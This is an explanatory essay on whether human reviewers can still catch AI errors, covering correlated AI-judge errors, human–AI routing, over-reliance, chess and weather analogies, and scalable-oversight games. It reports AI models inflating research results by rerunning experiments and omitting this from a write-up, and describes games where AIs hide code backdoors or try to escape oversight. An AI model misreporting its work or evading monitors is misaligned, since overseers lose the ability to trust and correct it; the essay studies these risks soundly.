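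Other studies find the same pattern on different material. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Still, in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 AI judges did better than any one of them, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

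Shared errors are a particular problem when one AI marks another's work, because a marker that makes the same error will mark it as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, and often overrated those from their own company most. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and size.

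In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models and also found that errors grew more similar as capability rose. They then tested whether a weaker supervisor is more useful when it makes different errors from the model it supervises. Small models labelled training data for larger ones, and the larger models gained more on tasks where the two had started out less alike. The supervisors were AI models, not people, but the result supports the general idea that a less accurate supervisor can still be useful.

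These comparisons may overstate how independent people are of one another. Kohli estimates that ten human judges count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the AI panel. However, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and the simulated human panels drew on the same annotators' answers, which is bound to make people look better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the paper does not compare people and models on the same questions.

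Even where people err differently from AI, the difference may be shallow. Much of Shi and colleagues' data comes from a test of cultural knowledge in which the reviewer marks each of several proposed answers true or false. Nearly every question has exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked more than one answer as true, people were right in 96 of the resulting disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one as true, it was right in 133 disagreements and people in 20. A developer could probably remove much of this human advantage by telling the model that there is usually one right answer.

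A similar doubt applies to the household robot tasks, in which the reviewer decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction. On one group of these tasks, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one that people accepted. So part of the difference is that people were more cautious. That is useful when missing a danger is worse than refusing a safe instruction, but a developer can make a model more cautious too.

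Some differences between people and AI look more substantial. In one of the deception datasets that Xu and colleagues used, people were better at noticing social manipulation and the AI was better at noticing technical threats. In another, people recognised signs of everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. These human advantages would be harder to replace with a single instruction, although more training might be enough.

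### Finding the cases where people are right

Jain and colleagues had the most success with routing. They had an AI fact-checker and, separately, 475 online participants judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate. The fact-checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

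The AI alone was 87.7% accurate, and the human raters' majority verdict was 80.6% accurate. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People were nearly 11 points more accurate than the AI on those sentences, but the overall gain was modest because they made up only 15% of the total.

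The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, and they did not test it on new ones. This probably makes the result look somewhat better than it would be in practice. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI, so the gain did not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

Xu and colleagues then tried routing on material from eight existing tests, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On the 952 questions in the final comparison, the AI scored 68.9% and people 49.9%. Opportunity was only 8.9%, and the best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. They calculated that a study this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with a small benefit or none.

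Routing had more room to improve results in the data from Shi and colleagues, but it achieved little of the possible gain. The table shows the results of all three studies, using human answers given without AI help.

| | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Best routing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 1,918 | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
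| Shi and colleagues, with Sonnet | 3,163 | 64.6% | 67.0% | 68.0% |

The one-point gain with Sonnet comes from pooling all eight datasets, and perfect routing would have gained 12 points. In a stricter comparison, Shi and colleagues took 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, and compared routing with either people or the AI, whichever did better in each combination. Routing scored 0.3 points lower on average, even though the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results. An organisation that already knew whether people or the AI did better on a given kind of task would on average have gained nothing by routing.

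Routing worked better in fact-checking largely because the AI's confidence there was informative. When the AI was unsure, it was often wrong, and human accuracy fell by less than the AI's. Routing depends on discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An AI that is right on 65% of questions and reports 65% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its score cannot help anyone choose between two cases. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's about 68%. On the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues used, the figure for GPT-5-mini was about 50%, no better than chance.

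Confident mistakes remain the main difficulty. People correctly judged 39 unsafe household tasks that a rule based on the AI's consistency would never have sent them, because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times the researchers asked. Across the tasks about safety and deception, the simplest confidence rule and two rules that looked only at the question's content all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections, compared with 3–4% on the other datasets. Routing was therefore weakest on the kind of task where AI developers would most want a human check.

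Shi and colleagues tried to avoid the confidence problem by using content rules. They gave an AI router a written description of where people had done well in the earlier study, including simple web searches and signs of social manipulation. On average, the router did no better than using the AI for everything. People's advantages on one set of tasks did not reliably predict where they would have an advantage on another.

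### What happens when people see the AI's answer

An organisation can also show people the AI's work and let them decide, instead of choosing between separate answers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 studies, had already found a poor record for such combinations before these studies. Jain and colleagues cite its finding that people have more difficulty adding value when the AI alone performs better than they do. This is the relevant case for overseeing stronger AI, although a review from 2024 covers older systems.

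One cause is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when one's own judgement would have been better. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of presenting their AI fact-checker's work, each with a separate group of raters, and compared them with a group that had no help. On the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdicts together did better than unaided raters when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

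Only showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. Individual raters were right 73.3% of the time with this help and 67.3% without it. They improved on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did no worse on the others. Apparently the AI was useful for finding evidence even where it judged poorly. Showing raters two AI arguments, one for each verdict, avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. The researchers suspect that people may have ignored the long texts.

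The study's best result, 91.3% overall accuracy, came from combining routing with evidence-only help. A larger group of raters used the AI's evidence to judge the uncertain sentences, and their majority answer was right on 84.5% of them. But some of these raters had taken part before, so they had more practice than the unassisted raters, whose answers gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. In a later round, routing to practised raters scored 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. Practice may therefore explain much of the difference between 89.3% and 91.3%. The comparison of separate groups is better evidence that the quotations helped, at least while the raters were inexperienced.

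By that later round, the benefit of assistance had disappeared. Unassisted individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and evidence no longer made a significant difference on the sentences the AI was unsure about. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that suits beginners can therefore be useless or harmful to more skilled reviewers. Routing still worked, because people were still better than the AI on the cases where it was unsure.

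Xu and colleagues also found that AI help improved people's accuracy mainly by passing on the AI's correct answers. On questions where the AI's confidence was low, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right. On questions the AI got wrong, the increase was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

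Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing up to three candidate answers in random order and hiding the AI's confidence. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it, a loss of more than two-fifths of the useful human corrections. Overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people did better on the questions Sonnet had got right. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would have missed the lost corrections.

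In one example, an AI gave a user a statistic that only made sense if the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who judged the exchange without help called it deceptive. Three others saw Sonnet's suggestions, which included both the view that the AI's statement was truthful and the correct objection to that view. Two of these three decided that the AI had not been deceptive.

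Dividing the work into smaller questions did not solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues tested a method in which Gemini broke each task into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. People's overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy where Gemini was wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Xu and colleagues found a different fault in an earlier version of the method. When given a conversation to check for deception, the AI might write questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

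Shi and colleagues collected their assisted and unassisted answers in separate rounds and could not show that they had assigned people at random, so differences between the groups might explain some of the effect. Still, the other two studies also found that people gained most from AI help when the AI was right, and Jain and colleagues ran separate groups of raters at the same time.

An oversight scheme that depends on people making different mistakes from the AI should therefore keep their judgements independent of the AI's. It could record a person's judgement before showing them the AI's, or show them evidence without a verdict. Neither measure is sufficient. Whoever selects the evidence influences the judgement, and a deceptive AI could mislead a reviewer with accurate but one-sided quotations. The raters in these studies also had little to lose by disagreeing with the AI, whereas professionals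 may face deadlines and other pressures that make over-reliance worse.

### Whether the advantage would survive stronger models

These studies may understate what people can do. Nearly all the raters were members of the public working online, and Xu and colleagues warn that experts might do much better, especially on the hardest science questions. Some of the test questions had been public for years, so the AI may have been trained on them. But most of the human scores come from several people voting, and a lone reviewer would usually do worse. In the fact-checking study, individuals averaged 75.1% and majorities 80.6%.

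The choice of test questions probably makes people look more useful than they would be in ordinary work. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks on which both people and AI had room to improve, so they required the AI they used for screening to score below 70%. They rejected a test of finding hidden flaws in code because the AI already scored 95.8%, and another on cheating by AI systems because it scored 96%. This is a sensible way to study how people and AI could be combined, but it means the 12.7% opportunity applies to tasks the AI finds hard, not to everything an overseer might have to check.

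Opportunity can never be larger than the AI's error rate. Suppose people still corrected about 37% of the AI's errors and got wrong about 24% of what it got right, as they did with Sonnet. If the AI's error rate fell from 34.7% to 4%, opportunity would fall to about 1.5% and risk would rise to nearly 23%. A routing rule would then have to be about 15 times as likely to choose the human answer in an opportunity case as in a risk case, instead of 1.2 times. The rules in these studies fell far short of that. The remaining errors could still matter a great deal if they were dangerous, but they would be much harder to find.

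The studies are also limited by the models they used. The fact-checker came from the Gemini 1.5 generation, GPT-5-mini is a small model, and Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Comparing the three studies can't establish a trend, because their tasks, participants and methods differed as well as their models.

Errors in the answer keys could also distort the results. In the fact-checking study, trained human raters produced the key, and Shi and colleagues accepted datasets whose answers were at least 90% accurate. When people make the same mistake as the key, a study counts the AI's correct answer as an error and the human mistake as an opportunity. Opportunity was 12.7%, so an error rate of even a few percent in the key could account for a noticeable part of it. As AI improves, errors in the key will cause a larger share of the remaining disagreements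 between the AI and the key. An apparent human advantage over a very strong model might therefore consist largely of mistakes that people share with the key.

A convincing test would use one of the strongest available models and a random sample of its real work. The researchers would need to know the truth independently of human and AI opinion, for instance by planting flaws in the work or waiting for observable outcomes. Expert reviewers would get as much time as they have in practice. The researchers would have to decide in advance how to choose which work goes to people, and they should compare the results with the best AI-only arrangement at the same cost, including a second AI reviewer, because beating a single unchecked model is too easy.

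If the arrangement with people caught more serious errors than the AI-only one, and did so again with the next few generations of models, that would be strong evidence that the advantage survives. If people were no longer right in any of the cases where the AI was wrong, the advantage would be gone. If they were still right in some of those cases but no rule could identify which ones, the advantage would still exist, but nobody could build an oversight scheme on it until there was a better way to choose which cases to send to people.

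Such a test would have to be large. Suppose routing changes whether the final answer is right in 2% of cases, for a net gain of 0.4 percentage points, as in the study by Xu and colleagues. Researchers would need about 10,000 cases, roughly ten times as many as that study compared, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level. Planting serious flaws would reduce the number, since researchers could concentrate on the errors that matter most.

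## How quickly machines have closed gaps in skill

Until somebody runs a test on that scale, the history of other skills is the best guide to how long human reviewers will have something to add. In chess and weather forecasting, which both have long records, people kept improving the computer's answers for years after it had become very good, but weather forecasters did so for much longer than chess players.

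### Chess

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. The next year he and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Six games are too few to prove much, but the computers seem to have cancelled out most of Kasparov's advantage over Topalov.

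For a while, teams of people and computers also beat computers playing alone. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament that any combination of people and machines could enter. Kasparov later wrote that the mixed teams dominated even the strongest computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing the machines to look deeply at the right positions.

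Unaided players were already falling behind by the end of 2006, when the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost 4–2 to the program Deep Fritz. When people stopped being useful as partners is less clear, because freestyle tournaments were rare and their rules and hardware varied. Schneier, writing in 2025, says only that the best computer began to win by itself "a few years ago". Useful teamwork therefore lasted at most about 25 years after Deep Blue's victory, and perhaps not much more than ten.

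### Weather forecasting

American government forecasters began running computer models routinely in 1955 and have worked from the output ever since. What is now the Weather Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, has scored its rain forecasts since the early 1960s. One of its measures is the threat score:

threat score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

For heavy rain, a hit is a place where forecasters predicted at least an inch in a day and at least an inch fell. The score leaves out places that forecasters correctly expected to stay dry, because those are easy to predict.

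In his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, Nate Silver reported the agency's estimate that its forecasters improved on the computer's rain forecasts by about 25% and temperature forecasts by about 10%. These percentages had stayed roughly constant as the models improved, which suggests that the forecasters' advantage might last indefinitely.

Two years later, David Novak and colleagues published a more detailed comparison. Over about two decades, the Center's day-ahead forecasts of heavy rain had scored 20–40% better than the two main American models, but only 5–15% better than the European model. The forecasters did not beat the best automated guidance for either rain or maximum temperature. That guidance combined many model runs, corrected their recurring errors and adjusted the results to local conditions.

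So the forecasters' steady lead was a lead over raw model output, and by the early 2010s better statistics could do much the same job. An agency that compared its staff only with the raw model would not have noticed. Still, people had been adding something for about half a century, at least twice as long as in chess. (AI weather models have since overtaken the leading physics-based ones on most measures, so the human margin has probably shrunk further.)

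### Why the forecasters lasted longer

A chess engine has the full board position, but a human weather forecaster may have radar images and readings that arrived after the weather model started its run. That part of the forecaster's lead over the model came from information more than skill. Chess programmers also get feedback much faster than weather modelers. They can play thousands of games overnight between two versions of an engine and keep the winner, while weather modelers get only one new day of weather each day and very few severe floods.

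Whether people could partly correct the machine's answer probably mattered too. A forecaster who suspects that a model's forecasts are too warm for a certain valley can lower them by two degrees, which helps even if the right correction was three. A chess player has to accept the engine's move or replace it, and a single bad replacement can lose the game. As engines improved, fewer of the moves people wanted to change were mistakes, so their changes began to do more harm than good.

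When people review an AI's work, rare but serious failures provide little feedback, which may help a human advantage last, as it did with floods. But the decision to approve or block an action is usually all-or-nothing, as in chess.

### Forecasting world events

Machines have recently closed a similar gap in a skill closer to judgement. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters give probabilities for the same events, such as whether a company will file to go public by a certain date. Metaculus combines the professionals' answers into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means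 the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Extending a straight line through the first four results would have put the professionals' lead at 30 points by spring 2026, growing by about 3.5 points a quarter, but the actual lead was 1.25 points. Metaculus says the early results were noisy enough to fit several trends, including no change.

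The last two results are too close to show which team is better. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions that season but lost by larger margins on many of the others. Individual comparisons suggest that people keep a slight edge, with nine of the ten professionals beating every bot in spring and four doing so in summer. The result also depends on knowing which bots to use, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

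A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. By July 2026 the benchmark's organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, were reporting that AI had probably caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

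Some of that parity may come from copying. On part of the benchmark, forecasters see the current prediction market price and can do well by repeating it. *The copier line*, an analysis of these questions, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. The Metaculus tournaments provide better evidence that the gap has nearly closed, because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

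### Judgement in AI research

AI companies often say that people still have better research taste than AI, meaning a better sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this by asking models to design experiments and interpret the results for eight AI research problems. The same separate AI wrote the code in every run, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

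The main measure in one paper is how much computing a model needs to reach a given score. A model that takes 10 hours to match what an expert achieved in 20 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The efficiency multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much computing a model used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. At the latest rates, a year brings a sixteenfold gain in efficiency but a gain of about 77% in final scores. These results are consistent if extra computing brings diminishing returns, since a model that works twice as fast then ends up only a little further ahead. The two measures would give very different estimates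 of how long a human advantage will last.

Experts kept an advantage in separating real improvements from noise, which matters for oversight. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The tasks also suited machines because they provided a clear score. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. No official submission from a model or an expert contained a truly new component.

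Models did much worse when the goal was a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still could not fully match the human method.

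Both of the original models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they knew this was misleading. Sol's write-up left out the repeated runs. TasteVal showed the same weakness in handling random variation, but here the models exploited it. People had to check every claim, and they caught the problem.

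The test may overstate the human lead, because it compares the models with one published success. Other researchers may have used as much computing power and found nothing, and the comparison leaves out their failures. TasteVal may understate the lead, because its problems are small and have quick, reliable feedback. Together, the two tests suggest that machines have overtaken experts at improving results on a known measure, while people are still better at finding new methods and at judging honestly whether a method works.

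Evidence on how well AI chooses what to work on is weaker, partly because researchers themselves disagree. Anthropic built a test from experienced safety researchers' choices between pairs of research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with those choices only 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers researchers went on to publish. The AI agents were better at finding the directions researchers were taking than at turning them into concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model with better ideas than theirs could score badly.

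People still make these choices at AI companies, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026). That does not show that they choose better than an AI would.

### Oversight as a contest of skill

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied oversight directly, by treating it as a game between an overseer and a stronger AI trying to defeat it. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

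*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

At equal ratings this gives 50%. When the opponent is 400 points ahead, it gives 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. (In chess, where a draw counts as half a win, the leading engines are probably more than 600 points above the best player, which would give the player an expected score of about 3%.)

The researchers took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then had the models play one another in four games and rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model had mastered the game. In noughts and crosses, for example, greater intelligence doesn't help someone who already plays perfectly.

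The slopes of the fitted lines differed from game to game:

| Game | The overseer's job | Who gains more from greater general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly killing the others | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
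| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseer | 9.4% |

The 400-point gap in the table is in general ability, and the gap in a particular game can be larger or smaller. Debate makes the judge less than two percentage points more accurate than a coin toss, which would be right half the time, even though it looks much safer than the other games.

These figures also assume nested oversight, in which a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If general ability counts equally for both sides and neither role is easier, oversight across a 400-point gap has a 9.1% chance of succeeding in one step and a 5.8% chance in two steps of 200 points. If overseeing is easier by the equivalent of 400 points, the chances are 50% for one step and 57.7% for two. Nesting therefore helps when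 the task already favours the overseer, but otherwise it can lower the chance of success.

All the overseers were AI models, which can improve with each generation, whereas a person's skill stays roughly the same. How well a person could oversee newer models therefore depends on whether those models get better at the game. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models were hardly better opponents, so if these trends hold, someone who could oversee today's models would do about as well against the next ones. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were better opponents, so the same person would do worse.

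But the lines are based on a narrow range of old models. Their general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so the researchers never tested a 400-point gap. Within that range, even the strongest models could not reliably beat the weakest overseers at Backdoor Code more than half the time. The 10% in the table depends on the lines staying straight beyond that range. Stronger models also hid their flaws no better than weaker ones, and won more often only because more of their altered programs worked.

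The games leave out much of what an overseer could do in practice. A company can take longer over a suspicious case, run the program in isolation, or refuse to deploy a system it does not understand. But researchers had to instruct the models to behave badly, and a system with its own reasons to deceive might try harder. Real attacks can also be spread over many files, while people could often see the flaws in these short programs at a glance. The method is useful for finding tasks on which greater ability helps the overseer more than the opponent, but the 9.4% figure is not the chance of controlling a real system.

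### How far ahead the trends can be trusted

Forecasts about AI have missed in both directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, from 2025, Nate Silver expected AI to need 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected 1–2. Cowen was much closer. By July 2026, as Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a few top superforecasters were no longer confident that they could beat the bots. Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they were close. (He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

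In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI has changed radiologists' work but not replaced them, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Part of his error was to treat reading scans as the whole job.

Trends can also change speed without much warning. The efficiency measured in TasteVal would have risen by about 56% in nine months at the rate that held until December 2025, but it rose eightfold at the later rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Other skills have improved more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' ability to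 predict the results of experiments had improved fairly steadily, and if that trend continued, models would not reach the practical limit until about 2030.

A trend in one well-measured skill is therefore a reasonable guide for perhaps a few months, but a poor basis for predicting the year in which an advantage will end. It is even less useful for predicting skills that nobody is measuring. A human lead that has held steady may still not last, as both the weather forecasters and the Metaculus professionals found. An oversight scheme that depends on human skill needs to test that skill often against the best available AI, including whenever a stronger model comes into use. On Metaculus, a 20-point human lead became a statistical tie in about nine months, so an organisation that tested its reviewers once a year could have relied for months on an advantage that had already gone.

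## What people on the spot know that an AI does not

Part of the weather forecasters' lead came from radar images that arrived after the computer model had started its run. This is local knowledge, meaning knowledge of particular people, places and circumstances. Unlike a skill, it doesn't come automatically with greater intelligence. A hospital's AI cannot deduce what a patient has told only a nurse unless there is other evidence of it. An advantage in information could therefore outlast an advantage in skill, but it could also disappear quickly if someone connects the AI to the right database.

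### Knowledge of time and place

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) made the classic case for leaving decisions to people with local knowledge. His paper *The Use of Knowledge in Society* argued against central economic planning. He allowed that a committee of well-chosen experts might have all the relevant scientific knowledge. But it would not know which machine was idle, what surplus stock a firm could draw on if supplies failed, or which cargo ship was about to sail half empty. Hayek thought almost everyone has some knowledge of this sort that others lack.

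Hayek gave two reasons why planners could not simply collect this knowledge. First, it goes out of date. In his view, economic problems arise only when something changes, and businesses keep going by constantly adjusting to facts that nobody knew the day before. Second, planners work from statistics, which have to combine things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on exactly those details. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions, using prices to learn what he needed to know about the rest of the economy. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

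AI has weakened the argument about statistics. A planner in 1945 had to reduce a shipper's business to a few numbers, but a language model can read all of the shipper's emails. AI has done less to weaken the argument about change, because it cannot read about an event until someone or something has recorded it.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have but cannot state. As the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "We can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but can't explain how. Cyclists keep their balance by steering along curves that depend on their speed, yet few could state the rule, and reading it would not teach anyone to ride. Tacit knowledge was a serious obstacle to automation as long as programmers had to write down every rule. It is much less of one for systems that learn from examples,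 which now recognise faces routinely although nobody ever managed to write down how people do it.

### Three kinds of local knowledge

An AI would have to acquire unrecorded facts, withheld facts and tacit skills in different ways:

| What people have | Example | How an AI could get it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts nobody has recorded | A warehouse gate has been sticking since Tuesday | Sensors, or asking the staff | Someone has to realise that the fact matters |
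| Facts people withhold | An engineer is about to resign | Disclosure, or inference from behaviour | Distrust, privacy law and self-interest |
| Skills people cannot put into words | A midwife senses that a labour is going wrong | Training on many recorded cases | Few cases, or recordings that leave out the cues |

Some knowledge belongs in more than one row. The midwife may be responding to a smell or to a change in the mother's voice, so a training set of written notes would lack both her skill and the cues she uses.

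Facts that people deliberately withhold from an AI are particularly useful for oversight because people can check its answers against them. For example, an auditor who has already counted the stock in a warehouse can ask an AI to report the count without telling it the answer. This can work even if the AI is more intelligent than the auditor. But the AI must not be able to find out that the auditor counted the stock, and the method only tests claims that somebody can check independently.

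### Testing whether people add information

Comparing a person's accuracy with an algorithm's does not show whether the person knows anything extra. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a better test. Let *X* be everything the algorithm sees, *Y* the outcome and *Ŷ* the person's judgement. If the person adds nothing, then

Pr(*Y* | *X*, *Ŷ*) = Pr(*Y* | *X*)

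If a person's judgement still helps to predict the outcome once the algorithm's inputs, *X*, are known, the person must be using something that is not in *X*.

Suppose that 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them will become seriously ill. An algorithm that sees only the records has to treat all 100 alike. A nurse who has talked to them marks 60 as worrying:

| | Become ill | Stay well | Share who become ill |
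|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse is worried | 26 | 34 | 43% |
| Nurse is not worried | 4 | 36 | 10% |

The nurse is wrong about 38 patients. An algorithm that predicts everyone will stay well is wrong about only 30, so it is more accurate. But the nurse clearly knows something, because if she or he had no extra information, about 30% of the patients in each row would become ill.

The value of that information depends on the decision. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures it as the best result anyone could get by using both judgements, minus the best result from the AI's alone. If a missed illness and an unnecessary admission are equally bad, the nurse's information is worth nothing here, because even the patients she worries about will probably stay well, so the best policy is still to send everyone home. If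 a missed illness is four times as bad, the best policy without her is to admit everyone, which leads to 70 unnecessary admissions. With her, the hospital can admit only the 60 patients she worries about. That leads to 34 unnecessary admissions and 4 missed illnesses, which together are as bad as 50 unnecessary admissions.

Alur and colleagues applied their test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had a standard risk score based on nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine and checked how swapping the doctors' decisions for the two patients would have changed the number of errors. In 1,000 pairs, swapping would have added errors in 42 and removed errors in 2. If the doctors had been using only the nine characteristics, the two numbers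 should have been about equal.

Yet the doctors' decisions did not look impressive. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were right in hindsight. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have raised that to 60% while still catching 98% of the patients who needed hospital care, compared with the doctors' 99%. (A higher cut-off was right 79% of the time but missed more than a quarter of those patients.)

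The result applies only to algorithms that are given just those nine characteristics. An AI that could also read the doctors' notes might have all the information they had. The test would also be harder to run with such an AI, because no two patients have identical notes. Alur and colleagues suggest using the AI's prediction as *X* instead. This is practical, but the test can then no longer separate knowledge from skill, since a person might add something by noticing a fact that the AI had been given but misjudged.

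*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to student advising at Georgia State University. In a trial that began in 2016, software flagged students at risk and five specially trained advisers decided how to help. For five kinds of help, the advisers' choices were related to students' later results in ways that the administrative data could not explain. Their notes mentioned money trouble, career plans and personal circumstances. The researchers estimate that two in three interventions were "plausibly" targeted using such knowledge. This estimate is closer to an upper limit than a count, because passing the test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it.

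### What happens when people overrule algorithms

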